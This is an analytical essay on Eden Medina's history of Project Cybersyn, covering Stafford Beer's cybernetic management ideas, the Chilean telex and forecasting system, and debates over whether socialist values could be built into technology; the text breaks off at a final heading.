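# Eden Medina's "Cybernetic Revolutionaries" (2011): The Argument and Structure of the Book

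## What does the book ask, and how does it set about answering?

Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is a history of Project Cybersyn, a computer and telex system that Chile's government began building in 1971 to manage its state-run industries. Telex was a network of teleprinters, which sent typed messages over telecommunication lines. Medina, a professor of science, technology and society at MIT, describes two utopian projects that came together in Chile, neither of which was completed: President Salvador Allende's attempt to bring about socialism peacefully, and an attempt to manage a national economy with up-to-date information from a computer network. Medina had told a shorter version of the story in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), an article in the *Journal of Latin American Studies*.

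### Chile under Allende

Allende won the presidential election of 1970 as the candidate of Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties. Medina puts his margin over the right-wing candidate, Jorge Alessandri, at 1.3 per cent of the popular vote. Allende promised to change the ownership of the economy while respecting election results, the rule of law and the freedoms of speech, press and assembly. Both supporters and opponents called this platform the "Chilean road to socialism". It set Chile apart from Cuba and the Soviet Union, and from Argentina and Brazil, which had military governments.

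Nationalisation was fast, and much of it was unplanned. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, in a process run by the State Development Corporation (CORFO). Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in his first year had been on the government's list. The government appointed "interventors" to run factories under state control, and the coalition divided these posts equally among its parties, regardless of how much competence each could supply. In July 1971 the opposition Christian Democrats proposed that Congress be required to approve every takeover.

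Foreign pressure added to the difficulty. The United States had given Chile more than a billion dollars in aid between 1962 and 1969. After Allende's election, it funded opposition parties and media, reduced its aid, used its influence to cut off bank credit and prevented Allende from renegotiating the national debt. Medina calls this an invisible financial blockade in *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from the book on MIT Press's website.

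Members of the government hoped that cybernetics could help them keep control of the transition. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener defined the field in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Medina adopts his wording because it is widely cited, but warns that no definition covers everything cyberneticians did. A basic idea in the field is feedback, in which a machine or an organism compares the result of an action with its goal and corrects the next action. Wiener and his colleagues developed the theory from wartime work on guns that had to aim at an aircraft's future position. The British consultant Stafford Beer later applied cybernetics to companies, under the name "management cybernetics".

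In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in a senior post at CORFO, wrote to Beer for advice, and by November Beer was in Santiago working with a Chilean team. They designed a system in which state-run factories would send production figures by telex to a central computer, where statistical software would check them for early signs of trouble. An economic simulator would let officials try out policies, and an operations room would let them see the state of industry and decide quickly. The team built a prototype, but only the telex network came into regular use before the military coup of September 1973 ended the work.

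### The question and its terms

Medina takes up an old question in the history of technology: "What is the relationship of technology and politics?" Her introduction divides it into four narrower ones:

1. How have governments imagined using computers and communications to change the structure of society?
2. How have technologists tried to embed political values in technical systems?
3. What makes this difficult?
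4. What can the study of a technology add to the understanding of a historical moment?

Medina's general answer is that technology and politics are "mutually constitutive", meaning that each helps make the other what it is. Politics shaped the design of the telex network, for example. The state computer company could offer Beer time on only one mainframe, and the blockade and dwindling foreign reserves made imports a concern. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed, so Beer proposed a network of telex machines around a single computer. The network in turn affected politics in October 1972, when the government used it to coordinate its response to a national strike. Flores believed that his part in this response persuaded Allende to make him minister of the economy.

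In the first case, the shortage of foreign currency explains why the network was cheap, but it does not show that socialist ideas shaped the design. The shortage would have constrained any Chilean government, whatever its politics. Medina needs separate evidence of socialist influence, and looks for it in the rules and working relationships that Beer and the Chileans planned around the machines.

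Medina accepts earlier historians' and sociologists' finding that technologies are the product of social negotiation as well as technical work. She sees no need to prove it again by uncovering hidden politics in Cybersyn, because the project's leaders discussed its politics constantly. It had a scientific director, Beer, and a political director, Flores. When Beer presented the plan to Allende in November 1971, the president insisted on a system that was "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". But a number of the engineers regarded their work as mainly technical, and Medina found that engineers in the factories often hid or overlooked the political side of the project, which helped them avoid conflict with labour.

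She also reverses the usual direction of inquiry by using a technical system to open the "black box of politics" (p. 7), a black box being a device that people use without looking inside. In Chile, the coalition, its member parties and the technical experts held many views of how to reach socialism, even though the phrase "political project" suggests that everyone involved agreed on an aim and a method. Arguments about what Cybersyn was for reveal how their views differed.

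Medina uses "political values" to mean the ideas and principles central to a political project, such as democracy, participation, liberty or state control. She uses "technologist" to mean a white-collar professional with technical expertise, such as an engineer, statistician, cybernetician or, at times, industrial designer. She avoids "technocrat" because in Allende's Chile it was an insult for people who valued technical experts above political change. After the coup, experts under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship adopted the word to signal that they were apolitical.

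Medina coined the term "sociotechnical engineering" for designing a technology, together with the social and organisational relationships around it, to uphold a distribution of power that suits a political project. Cybersyn's software, for instance, depended on a model of production in each factory. A decision to have workers help build that model would be part of sociotechnical engineering, even though it changes nothing in the computer. A later government, or a careless one, could therefore keep the equipment but alter those relationships, with very different political results, and Medina includes totalitarianism among the possibilities.

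### The evidence

Medina worked from interviews, project papers and the press. The notes to the 2006 article give a good idea of the material. She interviewed Beer in Toronto in 2001, and in Chile she spoke to Flores, to the computer scientist Isaquino Benadof and to other officials and engineers. Beer's papers at Liverpool John Moores University supplied letters, telexes, reports and schedules. Roberto Cañete, who interpreted for Beer, had a private collection that included a government report from the week before the coup. For public reactions she used the Chilean magazines *Ercilla* and *Qué Pasa* and the British *New Scientist*. Some of the project's documents survived the coup only because team members carried them out of CORFO's headquarters.

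The letters and telexes are the strongest part of this record. They are dated, and their writers did not know how events would turn out, so Medina can follow disagreements month by month. The interviews serve as a check on the papers. In Beer's design, a factory's interventor would receive the first warning of a problem and have time to correct it before higher officials heard of it, but Benadof recalled that his office sent its results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. A historian who had only Beer's reports could easily have assumed that the system worked as designed.

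Some events are poorly documented. In the best-known scene, Beer explains his model of an organisation to Allende and comes to the top level, which he had reserved for the president. Allende leans back and says, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Medina notes that every published account of this meeting derives from Beer. She adds an interview with Cañete, who was in the room, but the interview took place more than thirty years later.

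The larger gap is the absence of factory workers among the interviewees Medina cites in the article, who were officials, managers, engineers and scientists. These sources can establish what the designers wanted workers to do, but they are much weaker evidence of what workers thought of it. Medina's own finding that most workers never knew about Cybersyn partly explains the lack of workers' views.

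### The plan of the book

The chapters run in order of time, and Medina attaches a claim about technology and politics to each. The periods here are approximate.

| Part | Period | Claim or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: Political and Technological Visions | – | Sets out the question, the terms and the case for studying Chile |
| 1. Cybernetics and Socialism | To mid-1971 | Beer and Popular Unity were working on similar problems, such as how to balance autonomy with cohesion |
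| 2. Cybernetics in the Battle for Production | Late 1970 to late 1971 | Political innovation can spur technological innovation |
| 3. Designing a Network | Late 1971 to early 1972 | Political goals and scarce resources shaped the design |
| 4. Constructing the Liberty Machine | 1972 | Technologists tried to engineer social relationships too, but assumptions about class, gender and engineering limited their idea of revolution |
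| 5. The October Strike | Late 1972 | Technology can shape political history by making certain actions possible |
| 6. Cybersyn Goes Public | 1973, to the coup | The cold war coloured how outsiders saw the system, and geopolitics can end a technology whatever its merits |
| Conclusion: Technology, Politics, History | – | Returns to the central question, and considers whether the design was too idealistic |
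| Epilogue: The Legacy of Cybersyn | After the coup | Follows the later lives of Beer and Flores |

Medina considers chapter 5 the most important from the standpoint of Chilean history.

### Chile in the history of technology and of cybernetics

Medina builds on historians such as Ken Alder, Gabrielle Hecht, who wrote on French nuclear power, and Paul Edwards, who wrote on American computing in the Cold War. They studied cases in which people pursued a political goal, such as national prestige or military command and control, by building particular technologies, and showed that the technologies then affected political strategy. Medina applies this approach outside the United States and Europe.

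In the history of cybernetics, Medina draws on Ronald Kline's thesis of the "disunity of cybernetics". Kline argues that cybernetics took different forms in different countries, periods and disciplines, whereas earlier studies had stressed American cyberneticians' ambition to create one universal science. He went on to write *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of that book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists some of the forms: a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation. Medina sees Chile as further evidence for Kline's thesis. A socialist government with few computers turned a British theory of management into something she doubts a richer country could have produced.

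She also objects to histories in which science flows from the rich north to the poor south. She points out that Chileans were in touch with cybernetics almost from its beginning. In 1949, three months after the first printing of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, a Chilean, Raimundo Toledo Toledo, wrote to Wiener for a copy and for advice on a calculating machine he was building. The letter shows early contact, but Toledo had read about Wiener in *Time* magazine, so the knowledge still travelled from north to south.

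The biologist Humberto Maturana is a better example. He was born in Chile, studied at Harvard, and in 1959 published a well-known paper on the frog's eye with leading American cyberneticians. Beer knew his work before Allende came to power, and later wrote an introduction to the English edition of a book by Maturana and his Chilean colleague Francisco Varela. Ideas did go both ways, then, though Medina concedes that the Chilean revolutionaries themselves tended to favor foreign expertise and technology.

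### An unfinished system, and the book's reception

Several of the Chilean computer pioneers whom Medina interviewed told her that Cybersyn did not deserve a history because it was never finished. Medina replies that innovative systems can be worth studying even if their makers never fully realise them. This answer is sufficient for most of her questions, because people argue about a machine's purpose while they are designing it and leave letters behind whether or not it works. The pioneers' objection is stronger for questions about the effects of the complete system, and Medina accepts in her 2006 article that nobody can know how it would have served Chile's revolution.

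Historians received the book well. The Indiana Daily Student's *Professor receives 2 awards for technology book* (November 2012) reported that it had won the Society for the History of Technology's Edelstein Prize and the Computer History Museum Prize. In SIGCIS's *2012 Computer History Museum Prize* (2012), the prize committee praised a "well-researched, insightful historical analysis" that brought together economic policy, managerial ideology, international relations and biography. Medina's MIT faculty page, *Eden Medina*, also lists an honourable mention from a section of the Latin American Studies Association. *Transitional programme*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, treats her and Andrew Pickering, a historian of British cybernetics, as correcting accounts that reduced the whole field to American military funding.

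Raúl Espejo was closer to the project than any of these judges, as Cybersyn's operational director. In *Review of Cybernetic Revolutionaries by Eden Medina*, Espejo (2012) found the account well researched and balanced, even where it was unfavourable to the project. But he thought Medina gave too much space to the designers of the operations room and too little to the operations research group, whose members modelled the factories and worked out the performance measures.

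Wells (2020), in *Eden Medina, Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, raised a more basic difficulty. Medina's argument depends on a similarity between Beer's ideas and those of Popular Unity, and Wells thought this similarity might be "too conceptual". She wanted more about practice, particularly how far the shared ideas had guided the system's design and operation.

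## Why did a socialist government turn to cybernetics, and what did it build?

The similarity that Wells questioned depends on Stafford Beer's unusual idea of control, which Medina explains in chapter 1. Beer came to this idea through the steel industry. Military service interrupted his philosophy degree, and after the Second World War he rose to direct cybernetics and operations research (the use of mathematical models to improve decisions) at United Steel, Britain's largest steel company. In 1950 a friend gave him Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Beer spent the next two decades applying cybernetics to companies, and redefined the field as the "science of effective organization".

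### Beer's idea of control

Beer classified systems by how fully people could describe them. A simple system, such as a window catch, has few parts and connections. A complex system has many more, but an engineer can still describe it in considerable detail. Beer was mainly concerned with "exceedingly complex systems", such as a company or a national economy, which nobody can describe in full. He proposed treating their parts as black boxes, so that a manager could learn how a part behaves by changing what goes in and watching what comes out, without needing to know how it works inside.

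Beer measured complexity by "variety", the number of different states a system can be in. Ten machines that can each be running or stopped have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible states between them. In 1956 the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published the Law of Requisite Variety, which holds that only variety can control variety. Suppose that, for any one response a manager might make, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then:

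number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A manager with four possible responses to 1,024 disturbances must therefore accept at least 256 different outcomes, however well he chooses. To hold the outcome steady, he would need as many responses as there are disturbances.

No head office has enough responses for everything that can go wrong in its factories. Beer concluded that control by domination from above was bound to fail, and called it "a crude process of coercion". He defined control as self-regulation, the ability of a system to adapt to change and survive. Medina explains (pp. 26–29) that he wanted to connect the parts of an organisation so that when one changed, the others could adjust without an order from the top. The resulting stability is called "homeostasis", a word biologists use for the way a body keeps its temperature constant. In a speech to UNESCO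 in 1969, Beer advised managers to change a system's structure and leave its internal behaviour alone, because a system with the right structure would tend towards the desired behaviour by itself.

### Five levels in one enterprise

The Viable System Model was Beer's plan for an organisation that could regulate itself in this way. He modelled its five levels on the human nervous system. In *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), the Spanish translation of the 2006 article, Medina uses a CORFO diagram to show how the model would fit a state enterprise with three plants.

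| Level | Who or what fills it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | The individual plants | Run production, and measure such things as energy use, raw materials and attendance |
| System 2 | An information unit | Passes the measurements between plants and up to the operations manager |
| System 3 | The operations manager | Keeps the plants working together from day to day |
| System 4 | A development department | Plans for the future, and connects daily operations with top management |
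| System 5 | The interventor and the board | Set the enterprise's direction and the output it must reach |

If one plant runs short of raw material, the plants and the operations manager try to solve the problem themselves. Systems 4 and 5 step in only if the shortage threatens the whole enterprise and the operations manager cannot resolve it within a set time. This gives the plants as much freedom as the stability of the enterprise allows and leaves senior managers time to think about the future.

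The model is also recursive, meaning that each part contains the same five levels. A plant is a viable system within an enterprise, which is a viable system within an industry, and so on up to the nation. The Cybersyn team first applied the model to CORFO as a whole. Committees for sectors such as textiles and steel made up System 1, and CORFO's executive vice-president was System 5.

Medina warns that the five-level enterprise was hypothetical and does not match the documented management of the nationalised firms, most of which had nothing like System 4. Even the team found the model hard to apply. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, recalls not knowing whether a finance department counted as an operating unit, or whether quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4. The team had read Beer's *Brain of the Firm* in manuscript, but it did not answer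 these questions, so they had to ask Beer or work out the answers themselves.

### A shared problem or a chance connection?

Medina argues in chapter 1 that Beer and Popular Unity were working on the same problem (p. 16). Both wanted to change an organisation's structure without making it unstable, and to give its parts autonomy without letting the whole break up. Beer usually dealt with companies, whereas Popular Unity was governing Chile, where it meant to transfer property and extend the state's reach while keeping the constitution and civil liberties.

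The parallel extends to conflicts between the two aims. Beer accepted that a company must sometimes sacrifice the needs of one division to those of others, and that only the top level could settle such a conflict. Allende promised to widen political freedoms, but he also said that his government would favour the interests of people who lived by their own work. In a London lecture in October 1970, before he heard from Chile, Beer said that gradual adaptation no longer worked in social systems and that he was "advocating revolution", by which he meant wholly new methods of government, without "bombs and fire" (pp. 39–40).

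A more ordinary explanation starts with a consulting contract. In 1962 the head of Chile's steel industry hired SIGMA (Science in General Management), the consultancy Beer ran. Beer was too busy to go, so he sent a team of English and Spanish employees. *Beyond Project Cybersyn*, a summary of research on Beer's work in Latin America, identifies the client as the country's largest steel producer. The work spread to the railways, and the team took on students. One was Fernando Flores, an industrial engineering student at the Catholic University in Santiago, who learned operations research at SIGMA and later read two of Beer's books.

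Flores was a dean at 27, and in 1969 he was among the young intellectuals who left the Christian Democrats to form MAPU, a small party that joined Popular Unity. His post at CORFO, the third-highest in the agency, was a reward for his loyalty and technical skill. It gave him the money to pay Beer's fee of $500 a day and the power to choose a team, at first mostly his friends. Flores told Medina that he had not needed to convince anyone, because the project cost so little by CORFO's standards.

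Without the student job, Flores would probably not have written to Beer. But the job does not explain why he thought that methods he had seen in steelmaking and railways would suit a socialist economy. The similarity between the ideas of cybernetics and Chilean socialism can explain that, though Medina claims only that it brought the two together "in part".

Even so, the likeness is very general, because Beer meant his model to fit every organisation that survives, so it was bound to fit Popular Unity. He regarded cybernetics as politically neutral and accepted that his tools could make capitalists richer or strengthen a fascist government.

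It is also somewhat unclear who in Popular Unity shared Beer's ideas. Espejo remembers that his early conversations with Flores went beyond the "centralised economic management strategies of the main political parties". Allende told the French writer Régis Debray that his government favoured a centralised economy, in which companies would follow the state's production plans. Beer's ideas therefore matched the thinking of Flores and his circle, and one side of Allende's thinking, more closely than that of the coalition as a whole.

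Wells also objects that the "deep conceptual similarities" Medina describes between management cybernetics and Chilean socialism (p. 40) partly blinded the team to practical realities. She suggests that the design may have depended too heavily on the socialists' political and social goals to be achievable. Her wish for more about practice is fair for chapter 1, which compares what people wrote and said, but Medina's account of the design partly answers it. The team used the vocabulary of *Brain of the Firm* as its common language and drew CORFO as a five-level system, so Beer's theory did affect the plans, though its effect on how factories were run is much harder to find.

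### The battle of production

In chapter 2 Medina discusses the economic reasons for wanting a new kind of management. Allende's government began by increasing wages and employment, expecting people to spend the money and factories to produce more. This worked in the first year. Medina reports that factory workers' real wages had risen by an average of 30 per cent by November 1971. Gross domestic product grew by 7.7 per cent, production by 13.7 per cent and consumption by 11.6 per cent.

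The policy depended on spare capacity. Once factories were producing all they could, hiring more workers lowered productivity, while demand kept rising. Shortages and inflation followed. The government now had to get more out of the industries it controlled to win what it called the "battle of production".

By the end of 1971 the government had taken over the mining firms and 68 other companies, more than one a week since Allende took office. In an essay in *How to Design a Revolution* (2024), Medina gives a wider count of more than 150 nationalised enterprises and says the state was running twelve of Chile's twenty largest companies. She writes that CORFO had no experience of managing the country's most important industries. Espejo gives the agency more credit because it had helped create and run key enterprises after its foundation in 1939. But CORFO had never run so many at once, and it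 usually relied on long printed reports with monthly or yearly figures.

Beer's approach suited these conditions because it promised to show a small number of officials where they were most needed. It also did not require replacing workers with machines, which would have made little sense for a government trying to raise employment. Medina concludes that "political innovation can spur technological innovation". The Chilean case supports this modest claim, because nationalisation created the management problem and gave one agency a reason to collect figures from hundreds of factories that had previously belonged to different owners. Medina argues against the assumption that innovation comes only from private companies competing in an open market (pp. 219–220). She does not claim that socialism encourages invention more than other systems do, and a single case could not show that.

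### From the factory to the forecast

Engineers from CORFO and the State Technology Institute, which Flores also headed, visited each enterprise to decide which figures it should send. They drew a flowchart of its production, chose about five critical measurements, and set a normal range for each. One measurement was "social unease", defined as the number of workers absent on a given day divided by the total number employed. The team then coded the model of the factory on punched cards.

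Suppose that a textile mill normally makes between nine and eleven tonnes of yarn a day, and one day makes only eight and a half. The figure would reach the forecasting software in four steps:

1. The mill sends its figure by telex. It does this once a day.
2. The telex room at CORFO in Santiago receives the message and forwards it to ECOM, the state computer company.
3. ECOM's technicians process it on the project's one mainframe, together with the figures from other enterprises.
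4. The Cyberstride software compares it with the normal range and with the mill's earlier figures.

The most sophisticated part of Cyberstride was its comparison of new figures with earlier ones, which used a Bayesian forecasting method that the British statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published in 1971. A low figure may be a temporary dip, a sudden drop to a new level, or the start of a steady decline. The program gave each possibility a probability. When new data arrived, it multiplied each probability by the chance of seeing those data if that possibility were true.

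Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the first low figure the program gives a probability of 0.7 to an accident and 0.3 to a lasting drop. The next day's figure is low too. If the chance of this is 0.1 after an accident and 0.8 after a lasting drop, multiplying each probability by the matching chance gives 0.07 and 0.24. Dividing each result by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.23 for an accident and 0.77 for a lasting drop. After two days' figures, a lasting problem is the more likely explanation, perhaps well before it would have shown up in a monthly report. The software then flags the mill's output, and the warning becomes what Beer called an "algedonic signal", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

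The information was never current enough for the real-time control that Beer's early reports described. Managers had to be reminded to send their daily figures, which frustrated the team. The project's first mainframe, an IBM 360/50, was so busy that processing delays exceeded 48 hours, and the team moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500. Espejo says data and reports usually arrived a few days late, and that the team called this "almost real time".

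The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notes on the book, says the delay made Cyberstride "a complete flop" as an early warning system. That judgement is right for a factory about to run out of fuel, but too severe for a slow fall in productivity, since the government's older economic statistics had taken six months to collect.

### What scarcity explains

Chapter 3 shows how much Chile's shortage of computers determined this arrangement. In 1968 the three American suppliers had fewer than fifty machines installed in Chile. High import duties discouraged companies from buying them, and ECOM refused requests from universities and private firms to protect its own position. Cybersyn could use only one of ECOM's four mainframes, so it depended on the 400 stored telex machines. Medina describes the result as a new approach to computer networking, which the team had to adopt because computers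 were scarce.

Cañete, Beer's interpreter, told Medina that the team sometimes won over factory managers by offering to install a free telex machine. Some owners of private factories asked to join the project so they could get one too.

The scarcity of computers also undermined Beer's principles. The system was meant to let factories regulate themselves, but with only one computer, all the calculations had to take place in Santiago. Shalizi points out that the software would now run on a phone, so every factory manager could have one. In 1972, a factory had to send its figures to the government to learn what they meant.

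Medina contrasts Cybersyn with Soviet plans to manage an economy by computer (p. 218). Soviet designers wanted to collect large amounts of production data to improve central planning and top-down control. The Chilean system was meant to send only limited information upwards and let factories manage themselves as far as the health of the whole economy allowed. Chile's smaller population and industry also made the task more manageable.

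Beer had been writing about selective information and the autonomy of parts long before he saw Chile's computers, so scarcity alone does not explain why Chile's system differed from the Soviet approach. His ideas also happened to suit a poor country, since a government with one available mainframe could hardly have copied the Soviets.

The two systems also had different functions. Cyberstride could report that a mill's output was falling, but it did not calculate how much yarn the mill should make or who should receive it. Managers and officials had to find the remedy, so Shalizi denies that Cybersyn was a planning system. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, likewise values it as a feedback system that left decisions to people, not as proof that a government could centrally optimise an economy.

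### What existed by 1973

The four components reached very different stages. Cybernet, the telex network, was the most complete and the only one the government used regularly, most famously during the October 1972 strike.

Cyberstride came next. To save time and money, Flores and Beer had divided the programming between the consultants Arthur Andersen in London, who wrote a temporary version, and Isaquino Benadof's team at ECOM, who were to write the permanent one. The temporary version produced its first results on 21 March 1972, and Beer sent a delighted telex to a colleague: "Cyberstride really works." The team planned to have thirty enterprises in the system by that August. Medina, citing a 1973 text by Allende, reports that by May 1973 the system included 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, or more than a hundred, which implies that the state sector had grown to at least 375. This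 government figure covers all the industries included, and the trouble over late figures suggests that fewer sent their data every day or used the results.

The economic simulator, CHECO, never got beyond experiments. Ron Anderton, an operations researcher in England, did most of the work, using a simulation language from the MIT professor Jay Forrester's group, while a Chilean team under the engineer Mario Grandi checked his calculations. Tests on national statistics gave disappointing results. Beer's team blamed the age of the statistics and took the failure as further proof that Chile needed faster data. Old data may well have been a problem, but a poor model would also have given poor results, and newer data would not have fixed the model.

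Trouble finding a building and late deliveries from a British supplier delayed the prototype operations room until the end of December 1972. Seven fibreglass chairs faced a set of screens, and buttons in the armrests let people choose what to look at. The screens showed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand. The slides were projected from behind the wall, and the screens had no connection to the computer. When Cyberstride produced a warning serious enough for the room, an assistant was to print the enterprise's name on a strip of acrylic tape and fix it to a panel.

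Allende tried the room on a hot day at the end of December, and the electronics overheated. "The projectors went crazy," the designer Rodrigo Walker told Medina, and pressing the button for one slide brought up another. According to a published account, Allende told the team that it would be good to have the room working and that they should keep going.

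## Could socialist values be built into the system?

The team could hope to repair the overheated projectors, but Allende had also asked for a system that would decentralise control and give workers a part in it, which was much harder to deliver. In chapter 4, Medina follows the attempts to meet this demand.

### Who hears of a problem first

The main protection for factories was a delay that gave an interventor time to act on a warning before his superiors heard of it. Engineers set this "recovery time" for each enterprise, and Beer called this work "designing freedom".

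Suppose the textile mill whose yarn output had fallen has a recovery time of five days. The interventor receives the warning and finds two spinning machines waiting for a spare part. If he gets the part and output recovers within five days, nobody at CORFO needs to know. If not, the warning goes to CORFO's textile committee, which can ask other mills for help, and then to CORFO's general management. In a difficult or urgent case, senior officials would meet in the operations room to discuss moving resources between industries.

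If the recovery time were zero, CORFO would hear of every problem immediately, and the interventor would have little independence. If it were unlimited, CORFO would never hear of any problem, even if clothing factories were running out of yarn. Beer believed that the right recovery time would give each enterprise as much autonomy as the system as a whole could tolerate.

Medina cites archived telexes showing that when a figure left its range, someone at ECOM alerted the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time (pp. 183–184). Benadof, however, remembered that nobody notified the interventors. In both accounts CORFO learned of the trouble immediately, so the interventor had no time to fix it privately.

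The equipment did not prevent this. The delay was an instruction to the people who sent the warnings, and a government facing shortages had good reason to want bad news early. Even the design of the operations room fits the rule poorly. *How to Manage a National Economy*, Medina's essay on the room, describes a warning panel with a red block for problems that had reached the level of an industrial branch, a yellow one for the sector and a green one for the enterprise. The green block suggests that officials might have seen warnings that the interventor was still supposed to handle.

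Werner Ulrich, a critic of the project, made a deeper objection in 1981, that even if everyone had respected the delay, the system would still have determined what counted as an emergency and when the state could step in. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, accepts the point. She adds that Beer wanted workers to help choose the values that set off a warning, but engineers and operations researchers almost always chose them.

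Factories did keep a good deal of freedom, for other reasons. Each sent only a few figures a day (about five in Medina's 2006 article, ten to twelve in the 2015 paper), so people in Santiago could learn little about the shop floor. Espejo and Benadof also had no authority to make a factory take part (p. 190). At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, the interventor was Raimundo Beca, who was also director of ECOM. When he left, the factory stopped work on Cybersyn. It was free to do so more because the project was weak than because of Beer's safeguards.

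### Workers and the models of their factories

Workers were supposed to take part from the start by helping to model their own factories. The team also planned training in the new tools and a simple operations room for each nationalised factory, with blackboards instead of screens. Beer had the folk singer Ángel Parra write a song for the factory floor, "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born". Herman Schwember, a member of the team, later drew Beer's five-level model with a worker at both the bottom and the top.

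The engineers had explicit instructions to work with the workers' committees, but Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, told Medina that they often talked down to workers or ignored them and dealt directly with management. In April 1973 he wrote to Beer that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea. Managers accepted the work as long as it gave them better tools for traditional management. "It is not even a halfway revolution," he wrote. The training plans had not produced results by the time of the coup.

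Kohn's evidence is persuasive because he was criticising work he had taken part in. Beca gave a more favourable account of MADEMSA, where employees used the production figures as a basis for bonuses and to encourage collective over individual output. But Beca was the manager, and bonuses for higher output are common under capitalism too.

Medina also questions the engineers' methods, which included time analysis. She compares them to Taylorism, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system of timing and dividing up work so that managers could control how people did it. Time analysis came from capitalist factories and put efficiency ahead of the quality of working life. She argues that by using it, the engineers risked creating relationships that contradicted Popular Unity's programme and fixing them in a computer model. The daily figures described whole plants, so they were poorly suited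 to supervising individual workers, although the studies behind them may have been more intrusive.

In December 1972 Beer made a more radical proposal in a report called *One Year of (Relative) Solitude*. During the October strike, workers had kept factories running, adapted machines to new tasks and distributed goods themselves. Beer saw this as a system organising itself and wanted to support it. He recommended that workers, instead of managers or government experts, control the use of Cybersyn and build the factory models. Nobody was better qualified to model a plant, he wrote, than a man who spent his life working in it.

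Medina contrasts this with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which described computers in American workplaces as a means of taking skill and control away from workers. She attributes the difference to the fact that Cybersyn did not automate labour and to Chile's politics, which gave Beer the freedom to imagine computers serving workers (p. 161). His proposal resembled "participatory design", which Scandinavian trade unions were developing at about the same time to give employees a say in workplace technology.

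One of her two main objections to it is that "the workers" cannot control a computer system as a group, so they would have to appoint representatives. Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, who studied participation in Allende's Chile, observed that such representatives usually grow apart from their fellow workers and become privileged administrators (pp. 162–163). But this is also true of trade unions, and it is a better argument for keeping representatives answerable than for leaving engineers in charge.

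Her other objection, from the 2015 paper, is more specific to computing. Once workers' knowledge is in the software, other people can use it without them. Suppose a spinner knows how fast a machine can run before the thread starts to break. While only she knows this, the manager has to ask her. If she helps put it into the model, a later manager can set the speed himself, and under a hostile government she would have lost some bargaining power by participating.

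### Buttons for men

The team tried to make the equipment in the operations room more democratic. The armrests had large "big-hand" buttons instead of a keyboard, so that people who could not type could use the room. Beer said this made the room suitable for workers' committees, not only for a government elite.

But he also expected the people in the chairs to be men. Typing was mainly women's work, and he wanted the men to have no "girl between themselves and the machinery", so the chairs had buttons instead of a keyboard. The men could also thump the buttons to emphasise a point. Medina concludes that the design reflected assumptions that men would keep most of the power and that "worker" meant someone in a factory, which left out clerical staff. A keyboard would have suited the skills of many women in those jobs.

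The finished room did not entirely fit these intentions. The designers had wanted buttons that moved 20 millimetres, but they could not get the parts. The final buttons moved only three, which must have made them unsatisfying to thump. People also found the controls hard to navigate. Medina notes that the surviving photographs of people in the room show women and children. This is consistent with her argument, which concerns the users the designers imagined. But a woman could press the buttons as easily as a man, so any exclusion would have come mostly from decisions about whom to invite.

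### The same machines under another government

Medina concludes that Beer tried to put political values into the technology but also relied on the social and organisational arrangements around it, which were weak safeguards. If Chile had built the system as he imagined, it might have supported democracy, participation and autonomy. Without those arrangements, the technology "could support many different forms of government, including totalitarianism" (pp. 215–216). She thinks a system is especially easy to reinterpret when it is new, belongs to a controversial political project, or requires people to change how they work.

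Others tried to separate the tools from the politics. According to Beer, members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, except for its emphasis on worker participation. In 1973 he received invitations to build similar systems for the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa. In April of that year, he warned that if people took the invention apart and altered its tools, the tools could become "instruments of oppression".

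The letters and invitations show that outsiders thought the equipment would suit other purposes, but no dictatorship ever ran it. Chile under Allende provides better evidence, because the interventor lost his recovery time and engineers bypassed the workers while the president who had asked for decentralisation and participation was still in office. A hostile government would have had little trouble removing arrangements that were this fragile under a friendly one.

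This makes it doubtful that the socialist values were ever in the machines. The recovery time depended on clerks and officials following a rule, and participation depended on whom an engineer chose to consult. The buttons were a physical feature, but they would have been as useful to a general who could not type as to a factory worker. The engineers' judgements were more fully built into the technology, because the software used the measurements and normal ranges they had selected. A factory could change those too, but only by having someone revise the model. Medina's broader claim still holds, since sociotechnical engineering includes the relationships around the equipment, but "embedding" is a misleading word for values that were often just instructions for people to follow.

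In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two ways in which a technology can be political. First, a particular design may settle a dispute in one group's favour. His example was a set of bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built low to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who rode them. Second, some technologies may require a certain kind of politics whatever their design, as nuclear power arguably requires central control.

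The historian Ronald Kline thought Medina could have done much more with Winner's essay. He compared the flexible parts of Cybersyn's design to Winner's bridges, and the accusation that Cybersyn was a centralised command system to Winner's argument about nuclear power. The bridge comparison is useful mainly as a contrast, since a low bridge keeps stopping buses after its builder has gone, whereas Cybersyn's safeguards needed people to uphold them every day. Medina's evidence also counts against the nuclear comparison. The single computer in Santiago made central control easier, but factories could ignore the system, and different rules about who received the results would have distributed power differently.

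### "Effective freedom" and its critics

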